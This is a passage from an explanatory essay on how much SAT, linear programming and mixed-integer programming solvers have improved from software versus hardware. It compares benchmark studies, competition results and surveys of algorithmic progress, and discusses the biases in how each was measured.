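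A more serious problem is that nobody checked the answers. *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) calls the experiment "bogus" because it gave solvers credit for wrong answers. On one unsatisfiable instance, zChaff reports "satisfiable" within a tenth of a second, before making a single guess, and Grasp gives the same wrong answer. Biere and colleagues found nine other contradictory results among the old solvers on the new machine, and seven among the new solvers on an old Sun computer used as a reference. They argue that correcting the errors would make the new solvers on old hardware look much better.

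Grasp's score of 73 is especially doubtful. It rose by only three on a machine with more than six times the clock speed, while siege's rose by 56. *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2024) reports later tests on 324 instances from the 2004 competition, in which a repaired Grasp solved 5 and siege solved 131. Without Grasp, the best old solver on the old machine is zChaff with 48. New software then adds 58, new hardware adds 45, and the two together add 147, or 44 more than the sum. With the team totals (87, 124, 124 and 198), the excess is 37. In both versions the combined gain is still larger than the sum of the separate gains, but by a good deal less than the headline comparison suggests.

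Fichte and colleagues also ran a set of solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style, without tricks for particular hardware. His DPLL program solved 6 instances on the Pentium and 4 on the Xeon, and his CDCL program solved 31 and 98. Clause learning was thus worth 25 instances on the old machine and 94 on the new one. Tuning for modern processors can't explain that difference, because Knuth did none. A likely reason is that learned clauses accumulate, so learning pays off more in a longer search. Some of what looks like adaptation may therefore come from general ideas whose value grows with the amount of computation, even though nobody designed them for large machines. (That DPLL did slightly worse on the faster machine is a reminder of how noisy the small counts are.)

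Twenty years of software research allowed the Pentium to solve 33 to 58 more of the 200 instances. That gain was much smaller than the gain from new software on the Xeon, but larger than the gain from running the old software on a new machine.

### Thirty years of solvers on one cluster

The SAT Museum avoids the problem of wrong answers. Biere and colleagues collected the winners of past competitions and some other historic solvers, repaired them to work with modern compilers, and ran them all on identical processors from 2016. Each solver had 5,000 seconds per instance and up to 127 gigabytes of memory. No two solvers contradicted each other in the final runs. Biere and colleagues wanted to answer a claim, which they attribute to the SAT researchers Karem Sakallah and João Marques-Silva, that SAT solving had seen no major breakthrough in close to two decades.

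The 2024 update gives exact counts. The third column of this table covers instances from the 2004 competition, and the fourth covers those from 2022.

| Solver | What it added | Of 324 (2004) | Of 400 (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp, 1997 | Clause learning | 5 | 7 |
| zChaff, 2004 | Later version of Chaff, with watched literals | 113 | 32 |
| MiniSat, 2005 | Shorter learned clauses, leaner code | 163 | 135 |
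| SatElite-GTI, 2005 | Preprocessing, with MiniSat as the search | 165 | 148 |
| MiniSat, 2008 | Search and preprocessing in one program | 210 | 190 |
| Glucose, 2011 | Better choice of clauses to delete | 246 | 191 |
| MapleCOMSPS, 2016 | Separate phases for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas | 247 | 237 |
| Kissat, 2020 | Local search and more aggressive inprocessing | 264 | 276 |

Biere and colleagues describe slow progress in most years, with a jump every three to five. By their own counts, most of the first big jump, around 2006, came from MiniSat itself, though they attribute it to preprocessing. The best earlier solver in the collection, BerkMin from 2003, solved 77 of the 2022 instances. MiniSat solved 135 without preprocessing, and SatElite-GTI solved 148 with it. Preprocessing may have contributed more later, once developers had built it into the solver, but each version changed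 several things at once, and they leave separating the effects to future work.

The pace of progress also depends on the age of the instances. On those from 2004, solvers had made nearly all their gains by 2011, and in the next nine years they solved only 18 more. On the 2022 instances, they solved 85 more over the same nine years. The older set alone would suggest that progress had almost stopped. The 60 instances still unsolved in that set may be very hard, or newer solvers may be better mainly at the kinds of problems that people now submit.

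Some evidence supports the second explanation. Developers test their programs on instances from past competitions. The 2022 winner, a modified version of the 2021 winner, beat its predecessor on the 2021 instances but solved three fewer of the 2022 instances in the Museum's runs. The 2023 winner, SBVA-CaDiCaL, solved 285 of the 2023 instances, against 232 for the 2022 winner, but on the 2022 instances it solved 272 and the 2022 winner solved 281. Its new technique adds a variable to a formula where this reduces the number of clauses. Teams contribute instances to the competition, and Biere and colleagues suspect that several submitted problems that favour such techniques.

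Gains in competitions don't always carry over to other uses. Biere and colleagues cite a test that used the winners from 2016 to 2020 inside programs for MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. The winners beat MiniSat on only two families of problems. But on a different task that also calls a solver repeatedly, CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a wide margin.

The Museum acknowledges that all four of its authors compete in or help organize the competitions, so they have an interest in showing progress. Still, the broad ranking holds on instances from seven years, including 2002 and 2011, before most of the newer solvers existed. Tuning can explain a few places in the ranking, but it can hardly explain the difference between 7 and 276.

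### Competition results to 2026

Kissat and its descendants have led the sequential track, in which each solver uses a single core, for the last three years. In 2024 a new version of Kissat solved 306 of 400 instances and the runner-up solved 290 (Heule, Iser and colleagues, *The Results of SAT Competition 2024*, 2024). In 2025 another variant won with 327 of 400, six more than the runner-up (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, 2025). The 2026 winner, which combines Kissat with a program that exploits symmetries in the formula, solved 276 (SAtRes, *Our FLoC 2026*, 2026).

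The organizers change many of the instances every year, and they have also changed machines and cut memory from 128 gigabytes to about 30, so the drop from 327 to 276 doesn't mean that solvers got worse. Comparing solvers from different years requires rerunning them on the same instances and hardware. In the Museum's runs, a preview of the 2024 Kissat solved 301 of the 2022 instances, 25 more than the 2020 version on the same hardware, and 290 of the 2023 instances, 70 more. Progress had therefore not stopped by 2024. Zucker's *SAT Solver Etudes I* quotes Biere's list of the main techniques, which include finding parts of a formula that must always have equal values and shortening clauses.

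The 2026 results also give a rough idea of how much computation it takes to solve additional instances. The sequential winner had 5,000 seconds on one core. The parallel winner had 1,000 seconds on 32 cores, or 6.4 times as many core-seconds, and solved 300 instances. The same parallel solver solved 301 with 200 seconds on 800 cores, or 32 times as many core-seconds as the sequential winner. These ratios are not proper compute-equivalent gains, because the machines differ and parallel solvers waste some work, but they suggest that solving 25 more instances can correspond to a large speed-up.

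Rules for choosing instances probably favour new solvers. For 2026, the SAT Competition required each team to bring 20 new instances. At least ten had to be too hard for MiniSat to solve in a minute but easy enough for the team's own solver to finish in an hour. Such a rule keeps out trivial and hopeless problems, but it also selects problems on which a new solver is likely to beat an old one. (The 2026 rules, in the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, also set up separate categories for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers.)

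### Why Grace found only 5 to 15% a year

Grace examined the competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011 and summarized the improvement as 5 to 15% a year, though most of her detailed results are higher. Each competition generates new random formulas, so for these she compared times at two points in the range of difficulty.

| Yearly reduction in solving time | 2007–2009 | 2009–2011 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
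| Industrial and handcrafted instances | 13% | 36% | 19% |
| Random instances, 25th percentile | 6% | 31% | 12% |
| Random instances, 75th percentile | 23% | 45% | 29% |

A 19% reduction in time means that solvers became about 24% faster each year. The organizers used the same machines in 2007 and 2009, but in 2011 they switched to machines with newer processors and 32 gigabytes of memory instead of 2. Some of the improvement between 2009 and 2011 may therefore come from hardware, though Grace doubts that hardware explains most of the difference.

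These rates still seem modest beside the Museum's results, and the choice of years does not explain the difference. In the Museum's collection, the winners of 2007, 2009 and 2011 solved 141, 173 and 191 of the instances from 2022, and 172, 207 and 246 of those from 2004.

Much of the difference comes from which instances count. For industrial and handcrafted problems, Grace followed 189 instances used in two consecutive competitions and excluded any that timed out from her averages. An instance that no solver could finish in 2007 but one finished in 2009 therefore adds nothing to her rate, whereas in the Museum only newly solved instances raise the count.

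Time limits affect measured progress because harder instances improved faster. Solving times fell by 9% a year for instances that had initially taken less than a second, by 14% for those that had taken 1 to 100 seconds, and by 24% for those that had taken longer. Grace gives every instance equal weight, while a count of instances solved within 5,000 seconds mostly reflects progress on the hard ones.

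Her baseline is also tougher, because she compares the fastest time by any entrant on each instance, whereas the Museum compares individual solvers. Pooling results like this can shrink the measured gain. In the Time Leap Challenge, new software on the 2019 machine solved 102 more instances than old software when the best single solvers competed, but only 74 more when each team pooled its results.

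Grace's method of averaging the times lowers her figures further. If one instance goes from 10 seconds to 1 and another from 1 second to 10, the average ratio of new time to old is about 5, as if solvers had become five times slower. A few of her instances did take two to ten times longer in the later competition. She herself notes a related bias, that instances some solver happened to finish unusually quickly in the first year get too much weight, so her rates are underestimates.

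Choosing instances after the fact has the opposite effect. Grace reproduces a list that Marques-Silva compiled to illustrate how fast solvers had improved. One instance took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a speed-up of about 16,000 times, but the list doesn't specify the hardware. Progress was uneven even in his later comparison of solvers on nine instances. Two were still unsolved after 1,800 seconds in 2008, and on five of the other seven the 2008 solver was slower than the better of two solvers from 2003.

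For problems that solvers could already handle, the best-controlled of these figures is the 13% reduction between 2007 and 2009, because the machines were identical, though it is probably too low. None of the records includes a comparable rate for problems that solvers previously couldn't handle.

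## Linear and mixed-integer programming solvers compared version by version

LP and MILP solvers have been sold commercially for decades in numbered releases, so a tester can run successive versions on the same machine. Much of the record comes from Robert Bixby, who founded the company behind the solver CPLEX in 1988 and co-founded its competitor Gurobi in 2008. He had access to the old versions and an interest in showing progress.

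### Three methods for linear programs

The constraints of a linear program define a region with flat sides. If a best solution exists, at least one lies at a corner. The simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947, starts at a corner and moves along an edge to a better one until no neighbouring corner is better. Each step takes little computation, but a large problem may need many steps.

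The dual simplex method starts from a plan that looks at least as good as the true optimum but breaks some constraints, and repairs the violations one at a time. It is especially useful when someone adds a constraint to a solved problem, because it can start from the old optimum and often needs only a few steps. MILP solvers add constraints to solved problems at almost every step of their search.

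The barrier method moves through the interior of the region. It takes few steps, but each one requires solving a large system of linear equations. It is often faster than simplex on large problems, and several processors can share its work, which developers have had little success achieving with simplex. Its answer lies close to a corner but not on it, so commercial solvers add a "crossover" step that moves the answer to an exact corner.

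*Linear Programming* (Bixby, 2022) gives timings for all three on an airline's fleet-assignment model with 4,420 constraints. All the runs used CPLEX 3.0 on the same workstation.

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Original ("primal") simplex | 27,765 |
| Dual simplex, standard rule for choosing steps | 2,440 |
| Barrier | 1,400 |
| Dual simplex, "steepest-edge" rule | 273 |

The steepest-edge rule accounts for both how far each possible step would move and how fast it would improve the plan. On this model, the choice of method and rule made a hundredfold difference.

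### What MILP solvers add

MILP solvers use a case-splitting search called branch and bound. The solver first ignores the whole-number requirement. If a variable that must be whole comes out at 3.5, the solver creates two cases, one with the variable at most 3 and the other with it at least 4. It then finds the optimum of each case, or node, again ignoring the whole-number requirement. No whole-number plan in that case can beat this optimum, so the solver can discard the case if it already has a plan at least as good. On its own, this search can need an enormous number of nodes.

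Presolve simplifies and tightens the problem beforehand. Suppose a warehouse can supply ten customers with up to 10 units each, and y is 1 if the firm opens the warehouse and 0 if not. A modeller might require total shipments to be at most 100y. A plan that ships 10 units to one customer can then set y to 0.1 in the linear program and pay only a tenth of the opening cost. Presolve can infer that shipments to each customer are at most 10y, which forces y to be 1 in this plan.

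Cutting planes are extra constraints that every whole-number plan satisfies but the current fractional answer violates. Take the problem of maximizing x + y for whole numbers x and y, possibly negative, with 2x + 2y ≤ 1. Branch and bound never finishes, because it can always make x larger and y smaller and still find a fractional answer. But x + y is a whole number and at most one half, so it is at most 0, and adding that constraint settles the matter. (In this case presolve can find it too.)

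Heuristics search for good whole-number plans early, for example by rounding a fractional plan and repairing it. They let the solver discard more cases.

*Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017) illustrates the combined effect with a supply-chain model. CPLEX 5.0, from 1997, needed 489,870 nodes and 3,466 seconds to solve it, while CPLEX 11.0, from 2007, needed 12 nodes and 0.63 seconds. Bixby doesn't specify the machines, but the fall in nodes owes little to processor speed. CPLEX 11.0 spent about seven times as long on each node because it does much more work there.

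### Bixby's tests of CPLEX

Bixby (2002), in *Solving Real-World Linear Programs*, concluded that machines and algorithms had each sped up LP solving by three orders of magnitude between 1987 and 2001, so that a model that once took a year took less than 30 seconds. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) quote this conclusion in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, reports an extended comparison for 1988 to 2004, with a speedup of 3,300 times from algorithms and 1,600 times from machines, or 66% and 59% a year.

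The factor of 3,300 compares the original simplex method with the fastest of primal simplex, dual simplex and barrier on each model. A user who doesn't know in advance which will be fastest may have to run all three, which can triple the computation, but this is a small correction relative to 3,300.

Bixby's best-known example is a production-planning model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables, which he ran on a 2-gigahertz Pentium 4. CPLEX 1.0 from 1988 took 29.8 days, version 5.0 from 1997 took 1.5 hours, and version 9.0 from 2003 took 59.1 seconds. Version 9.0 was about 43,500 times as fast as version 1.0.

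This model is atypical, with a speed-up 13 times the average that Bixby reports. Between 1997 and 2003, the solver became about 90 times faster on it, whereas the average gain between 1997 and 2001 over 677 models was a factor of 2.3. Very large models gained more, over 20 times for those with more than 500,000 constraints. The model's size also makes the comparison unfair to the 1988 version. In the 1980s people regarded the airline model above, with about a hundredth as many constraints, as unsolvable, so CPLEX 1.0 was not designed for a model like this one. In terms of Christiano's two matches, this test takes place entirely on the new machine.

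In late 2007, Bixby ran twelve versions of CPLEX, from 1.2 (1991) to 11, on 1,892 MILP models from industry and universities. He used identical machines and a limit of 30,000 seconds per model. He compared each version with the next using the geometric mean of the ratios of their solving times.

Two versions of CPLEX brought unusually large speedups. Version 3.0, in 1994, was nearly 5.5 times as fast as its predecessor, a gain Bixby attributes to a mature dual simplex method. Version 6.5, in 1998, was more than 10 times as fast as version 6.0, because its developers set out to implement as much as they could of about thirty years of published theory.

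Much of that theory concerned cutting planes, which Ralph Gomory had developed in general form in the late 1950s. In 1983 and 1987, other researchers modified commercial solvers to show that cutting planes and presolve could solve real problems that had seemed intractable. Yet the MILP methods in commercial products remained largely those of the 1970s. Bixby thinks the success of those products led to stagnation. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment that switched off one type of cut at a time. The solver's performance fell most without Gomory's mixed-integer cuts, the oldest type.

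The 1998 jump is therefore a poor measure of how much a year of research yields, since it came from decades of ideas introduced at once. It also doesn't seem to have come from adapting to bigger machines, because the demonstrations of the 1980s had worked on the computers of the time. Hardware had limited some earlier methods, though. In the 1960s, one of the first commercial MILP programs ran on a computer with only tape storage, so it had to follow each branch to the bottom before trying another.

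### The best solvers of 2001 and 2020

Koch and colleagues compared generations of solvers. For each problem, their old time is the fastest by any tested solver from about 2001 (CPLEX 7 and Xpress 14, plus MOSEK 3 for LP). Their new time is the fastest by CPLEX 12.10, Gurobi 9.0 or Xpress 8.11, plus MOSEK and COPT for LP. They chose this method because leading solvers with the same average speed can differ by a factor of 1,000 on a single problem. The method assumes that users always pick the fastest solver for each problem, both in 2001 and in 2020.

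Koch and colleagues measured hardware progress using a part of CPLEX that had apparently not changed between versions 7 and 12.10, since both took the same number of steps on every problem. It took an average of 1,146 seconds on an 870-megahertz Pentium III and 56 seconds on an eight-core Intel i7, a speedup of about 20 times. When other work kept the whole i7 busy, its time rose to 121 seconds and the speedup fell to about 9 times.

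Their 60 linear programs came mostly from public benchmarks, and their 339 MILP problems came from the 2003, 2010 and 2017 editions of MIPLIB, a public library of such problems. They left out problems that were solved too quickly to time and MILP problems that no new solver finished within six hours. They ran the rest on the i7 and gave the old solvers up to 24 hours.

| | LP | MILP |
|---|---|---|
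| Problems tested | 60 | 339 |
| Solved by both old and new | 56 | 105 |
| Average speed-up from software | 9 | 50 |
| Software gain per year | 12% | 22% |
| Speed-up including hardware | 180 | 1,000 |

Speedups on individual problems varied widely around these averages. On one MILP problem, old and new solvers both took about two seconds. On several others, the old solvers took up to 6,000 seconds and the new ones took at most one second. The slowest problem that the old solvers could finish in a day took the new ones less than three minutes.

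Part of the factor of 50 comes from using more of the same chip, because the new solvers could run on eight cores while the old MILP solvers could use only one. Eight cores can speed up a search by at most about eight times, and usually by much less, so most of the factor of 50 must come from better methods.

The factor of 50 also covers only the 105 problems that both generations solved. Of the 240 problems from the 2017 edition, 149 could not be solved by any old solver in a full day on the modern machine. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average for these. Koch and colleagues decline to turn this into a speed-up. To show why, they calculate one for the 2017 problems in several ways, counting each unsolved problem at the time limit, or at ten or a hundred times the limit as a penalty.

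| Time limit | No penalty | Tenfold penalty | Hundredfold penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

The same solvers on the same problems yield anything from 37 to 8,125.

With 24 hours instead of two, and so twelve times as much computation, the old solvers solved only 14 more problems. New software solved 149 more in the 2017 set alone. As with SAT, better methods solved far more additional problems than a faster machine would have.

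New methods and new machines combine less well in MILP than in SAT, where each made the other more valuable in the Time Leap Challenge. Most new MILP methods reduce the number of nodes, while recent chips mainly offer more cores, which help by processing many nodes at once. The old solvers finished two of the 339 problems at the first node and the new ones finished 25, and extra cores are of little use for such problems. Koch and colleagues conclude that hardware and algorithms now partly work against each other. That makes it more likely that the new MILP methods would also have helped on older machines, although nobody could check this directly because the new solvers don't run on the Pentium.

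### Why 780,000 and 50 can both be right

*The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper, cites an estimate that MILP solvers became 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015, not counting hardware gains. That is about 1.8 times faster each year, compared with the 1.2 times that Koch and colleagues found for 2001 to 2020.

The larger figure seems to come from a running product of speedups that Bixby began. He multiplied the gains between successive CPLEX versions to get a speedup of about 29,500 times for 1991 to 2007, then multiplied that by the gains between successive versions of Gurobi, whose first release roughly matched CPLEX 11. The product was about 470,000 by 2012 and over 1.3 million in his 2017 slides.

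The often-quoted doubling every 13 months also comes from Bixby's data. Hernandez and Brown extended the data to 21 years in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, mainly to compare it with their own results on neural networks. They noted that Bixby, as head of Gurobi, had an incentive to show large gains, and that they knew of no related field with faster measured progress.

According to Koch and colleagues, Andrea Lodi directly compared the first and last CPLEX versions in the chain, 1.2 and 11.0, on 1,734 models and found an average speed-up of 67.9. The chain gives a speed-up 435 times as large for the same two versions.

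Both methods are biased, as a small invented example shows. The entries are solving times in seconds, with a time limit of 30,000.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Model B | unsolved | unsolved | 300 |

Comparing version 1 directly with version 3, with the unsolved run counted as 30,000 seconds, gives a speed-up of 100 on each model. Bixby's method drops a model from a step if neither version solves it. The first step therefore includes only model A and gives a speed-up of 100. The second includes both models, with speed-ups of 1 and 100, and their geometric mean is 10. Multiplying the two steps gives a total speed-up of 1,000.

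The chained figure depends on gains that nobody observed, since it is correct only if version 1 would have needed about 3 million seconds, or 35 days, to solve model B. The direct comparison gives a lower estimate because it assumes version 1 would have finished exactly at the time limit. Bixby called his figure of 29,000 a "projected" improvement. On a similar set of models, CPLEX 1.2 solved only 15% within the limit, against 67% for version 11.0, so most of the direct comparison depends on runs that the limit cut short.

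The measure can't be the total time spent on all the models, with 30,000 seconds recorded for each failure, as Hernandez and Brown described it. If version 11.0 failed on a third of the models, those failures alone took up a third of the maximum possible time, so the total could have fallen at most threefold. The time limit probably does make the estimate for each step conservative, as they expected, but the changing set of models inflates the product of the steps.

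The jumps of 1994 and 1998, which together contributed a factor of about 55, also came before Koch and colleagues' starting point. Without them, the factor of 780,000 falls to about 14,000, which is still 49% a year, so they explain only part of the difference.

| MILP comparison | Years | Speed-up | Gain per year | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 1.2 to 11 | 1991–2007 | 29,500 | 90% | chained |
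| CPLEX 1.2 to 11 | 1991–2007 | 68 | 30% | direct |
| CPLEX 5 to 8 | 1997–2002 | 12 | 64% | direct |
| CPLEX 8 to 12.5 | 2002–2012 | 4.7 | 17% | direct |
| Gurobi 1 to 7 | 2009–2017 | 43 | 60% | chained |
| Best solvers available | 2001–2020 | 50 | 22% | direct |

The direct comparisons since 2001 agree fairly well, with gains of 17% and 22% a year. The measured gain depends heavily on which problems are included. Between CPLEX 5 and 8, the average gain was 12-fold, but it was 528-fold for models that had taken the older version more than 27 hours. Between CPLEX 8 and 12.5, the gain was up to 79-fold on the hardest models, against an average of 4.7-fold.

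Even the company's own figures for the same versions vary. Bixby reported in 2012 that Gurobi became 16.2 times faster between versions 1.0 and 5.0. His 2017 slides give 9.3 times for the same two versions, and he doesn't explain the change.

Koch and colleagues have a commercial tie too, since Berthold works for FICO, which sells Xpress. They acknowledge that developers have tuned their solvers heavily on MIPLIB, which favours the new versions. They also ran every solver with its default settings, which developers may have chosen more carefully in recent versions. But their estimate leaves out the problems that only new solvers could handle, which makes it too low.

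Such differences can reverse the conclusion about whether software or hardware gained more. According to Bixby's 2017 slides, then-current MILP software on a 1991 machine would be about 300 times faster than 1991 software on a then-current machine. His 1.3-million-fold software gain therefore implies a hardware gain of about 4,300-fold. If Lodi's factor of 68 replaces the CPLEX part of the chain, the software gain falls to about 2,900-fold, and the old software on the new machine would be slightly faster.

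Later accounts still give a wide range. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the MILP speed-up since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude, including hardware gains. Koch and colleagues, one of its two sources, found a speed-up of three orders of magnitude.

The best-supported rate of software progress is about 20% a year for problems that solvers could already handle in 2001. Progress was certainly faster on harder problems, but the amount measured depends mostly on the solvers' time limit.

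### Linear programming after 2004

LP software improved much more slowly after the gains of the 1990s. In 2012 Bixby wrote that the standard algorithms had essentially not improved since 2004. By 2022 he had revised this slightly, saying that there was no significant improvement until about 2015, followed by a gain of about three times for simplex on large models.

This is compatible with the ninefold gain for 2001 to 2020. That period includes the last years before the slowdown, and Koch and colleagues observe that the best choice of solver and algorithm in 2020 was faster than the best choice in 2001, even though a given algorithm in a given solver often didn't get faster. This was partly because barrier methods made better use of several cores. They describe theoretical progress in LP as quite limited.

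Progress slowed even though faster linear programming was still needed. By Bixby's count, difficult linear programs prevent about 2% of real MILP problems from being solved. In one scheduling model, the first linear program took 18 hours to solve, and after 92 days the solver had processed only 1,710 nodes.

Solving some very large problems required more memory as well as better software. For a linear program with 29 million variables, published in 2008, the barrier method needed about 256 gigabytes of memory, which few machines then had. The first solution, in 2009, took 139 days because the solver kept swapping data to disk. A later run took 16.5 hours with modern software and 88 cores, but the machines were too different to tell how much of the speedup came from software.

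### Methods for graphics processors

The main recent change in LP is a family of methods that run well on GPUs. Simplex and barrier both rely on factorizing large matrices that are almost all zeros, which GPUs do poorly. As of 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading LP or MILP solver that used GPUs.

The primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG) avoids factorization. For the problem of minimizing c·x subject to Ax = b and x ≥ 0, it keeps a trial plan x and a list y of prices, one for each constraint, and repeats two updates:

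1. x_new = max(0, x − τ(c − Aᵀy))
2. y_new = y + σ(b − A(2x_new − x))

The first update increases the variables that look favorable at the current constraint prices and decreases those that look unfavorable. The second changes each constraint's price according to how far the plan misses that constraint. The constants τ and σ set the step sizes. Most of the computation is multiplication by A and its transpose, which a GPU can spread over thousands of cores. Each round takes little computation, but the method may need very many rounds, and it approaches the optimum without reaching it exactly.

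PDLP, a solver that Google researchers and others introduced in 2021, made PDHG practical for linear programs on ordinary processors. Among other changes, it periodically restarts the method from a better point. A GPU version, cuPDLP, followed in 2023. *cuPDLPx* (Lu, Peng and Yang, 2025) then changed how the method averages its steps, when it restarts and how it balances the plan against the prices. The paper tests the new version on a single Nvidia H100 GPU with 49 benchmark problems, after presolve by Gurobi. The times are averages in seconds, with unsolved problems counted at the time limit.

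| Solver | Error tolerance 10⁻⁴ | Error tolerance 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| cuPDLP | 48.8 | 187.2 |
| cuPDLP-C (cuPDLP rewritten in C) | 19.3 | 103.8 |
| HPR-LP (a competing method) | 11.9 | 53.2 |
| cuPDLPx | 7.1 | 33.7 |

At the looser tolerance, cuPDLPx is nearly seven times as fast as the 2023 original. Rewriting the original in a faster programming language had already made it 2.5 times as fast. cuPDLPx is also 1.7 times as fast as its strongest competitor. These are the developers' own tests, but they hold the hardware fixed, and they show rapid software progress on a type of chip that LP solvers had only just begun to use.

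Comparing PDHG with simplex and barrier is different, because the methods run best on different chips. PDHG doesn't need a GPU, and the first PDLP ran without one, but much of its advantage depends on GPUs. This line of progress would therefore probably have been much weaker on a stock of ordinary processors frozen in 2004. GPUs had been important in scientific computing for about a decade before leading LP solvers used them, so software could take many years to catch up with the chips in place at a freeze.

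MILP has benefited less from GPUs. A GPU works best when all its cores execute the same instruction on different data, whereas each node of a MILP search needs different computations. The search also needs exact corner solutions to restart from, and PDHG supplies these only after an extra crossover step.

### Releases up to 2026

Gurobi's own announcements are the most recent version-by-version figures. Each gives the average gain over the previous release on the company's internal models.

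| Release | MILP | MILP, models over 100 seconds | LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi 10.0 (2022) | 13% | 24% | 10% |
| Gurobi 13.0 (2025) | 8% | 16% | 0.6% |
| Gurobi 14.0 (2026) | 26% | – | 23% |

In the company's earlier figures, each version from 2.0 to 7.0 was 1.3 to 2.5 times as fast as the one before. The recent MILP gains are smaller, but at roughly one release a year they are close to the 22% a year that Koch and colleagues found for the two decades to 2020. Koch and colleagues also observed that new ideas help a smaller and smaller share of problems, which would explain why large jumps have become rare.

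The 0.6% gain for LP in version 13.0 fits Bixby's account of a mature field, but the 23% gain in version 14.0 suggests that the field still has some room to improve. Version 13.0 also introduced PDHG, with optional GPU support, for very large linear programs where a rough answer is enough. Gurobi reported that PDHG was 74% faster in version 14.0, about three times the gain of its older LP methods.

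## Surveys across many algorithms, including fields with little progress

Chess, SAT and linear programming may be unusual, because people are more likely to keep careful records in a field that is improving. Surveys of many fields can check for this bias, but they are cruder, since most rely on published results instead of rerunning old programs.

### Grace's six fields

Grace covered SAT, games, factoring, physics simulation, operations research (mainly MILP) and machine learning. She gathered her data from competitions, rating lists, tables of records and other people's talks and papers, and called the result "a collection of first glances". Her main estimate is that gains from better algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as gains from better hardware, which would mean that algorithms account for a third to a half of all progress.

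Few of her sources held the hardware fixed. For the others, she estimated total progress and subtracted an approximate contribution from hardware, so any error in the hardware estimate carries over to the software estimate.

Go programs improved by about one stone a year over three decades. A stone is an extra piece that the weaker player puts on the board at the start as a handicap. In a yearly challenge that ran until 2000, the best program played strong teenagers with a handicap in its favour. The smallest winning handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in a single year, but didn't fall at all during one three-year stretch. To estimate the effect of hardware, Grace used experiments in which Go programs simulated different numbers of games before each move. Doubling the number of simulated games added around 100 Elo points in the middle of the range and fewer at the top. She judged this consistent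 with hardware producing about half of the progress. But she had no record of the machines used in the challenge, and programs on the online server that supplied much of her later data could run on any hardware.

Grace's physics data come from a 2004 report that argued for spending on large-scale simulation. In simulations of magnetic fusion, software and hardware contributed about equally to the increase in effective speed. In simulations of spin models, which are simple models of magnetism, faster computers brought a speedup of three orders of magnitude between 1970 and 1995 (32% a year), and better algorithms brought another seven (91% a year). Grace suspects that the report's examples were chosen because they showed progress.

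Factoring means finding the prime numbers whose product is a given large number. The largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year, from around 20 digits in the 1970s to 222. The computing power used to set these records also grew about ten-thousand-fold in two decades, so Grace could not tell how much of the progress came from software.

Some machine-learning tasks showed little progress. Programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences reached 90% accuracy in 1992 and 93.2% in 2008. Their error rate fell by about a third, though the tests were not strictly comparable.

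The headline estimate therefore depends mainly on chess, Go and physics. The factoring data were inconclusive, the MILP solvers doubled in speed every year, and the machine-learning data don't separate software gains from hardware gains. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats the estimate "with low confidence" and notes that nobody has updated it since 2013.

Grace also warns that the problems that come to mind first may be those where progress was especially fast, and that people who report on progress often want to make a point. She says MILP attracted attention because it had improved. Even a fair choice of problems would favour qualities that are easy to measure, such as a speech recogniser's accuracy in one setting, over vaguer ones, such as the range of settings in which it works. She would treat many of her figures as optimistic, but they are still useful for judging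 how fast progress can be.

Software and hardware improve at surprisingly similar rates. Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?* suggests that there are always plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but researchers need faster computers to explore them. If so, freezing the stock of chips would also slow software research. The post predicts that single-core programs will improve more slowly now that single cores are gaining little speed. Single-core SAT solvers kept improving up to 2024, but this is only weak evidence against the idea, because developers can test a single-core program on many cores at once.

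### Tracing algorithms through textbooks

In 2010 the US President's scientific advisers wrote that in many areas, gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. Their evidence was Bixby's work on linear programming. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Sherry and Thompson tested whether such gains were typical.

They chose eleven subfields of computer science from the courses of 20 leading universities, and took one textbook per subfield for each decade since the 1960s, where one existed. These 57 textbooks gave them 113 algorithm families, each a set of methods for the same problem, such as sorting a list. They traced the methods in each family through more than 1,137 research papers. Because textbook authors had picked the problems, the survey could include fields with no progress.

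A method counted as an improvement only if it reduced the family's worst-case time complexity, meaning how the number of steps grows with input size n on the hardest inputs. Complexity excludes constant factors and slower-growing terms, so a method that needs 0.5(n² + n) steps has complexity n².

One of the families is the maximum-subarray problem, which is to find the unbroken stretch with the largest sum in a list of positive and negative numbers. The first method, from 1977, adds up every stretch separately. The fastest, from 1982, goes through the list once and tracks the largest sum of any stretch ending at the current number, which is either the previous such sum plus this number or this number alone. The table shows the steps needed for a million numbers and the time they would take at a billion steps a second.

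| Method | Complexity | Steps for n = 1 million | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force, 1977 | n³ | 10¹⁸ | 32 years |
| Grenander, by 1979 | n² | 10¹² | 17 minutes |
| Shamos, by 1979 | n log n | 2 × 10⁷ | 0.02 seconds |
| Kadane, 1982 | n | 10⁶ | 0.001 seconds |

Dividing the first number of steps by the last gives the speed-up, in this case a trillion. That averages 87% a year over the 44 years from 1977 to 2021, but the whole gain came in the first five. No further improvement in complexity is possible, because any method has to read all n numbers.

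The gain also depends on the computer. A machine limited to a billion steps can use the 1977 method on at most 1,000 numbers, and at that size the 1982 method is a million times faster rather than a trillion. Christiano wanted to separate out this dependence on scale in chess.

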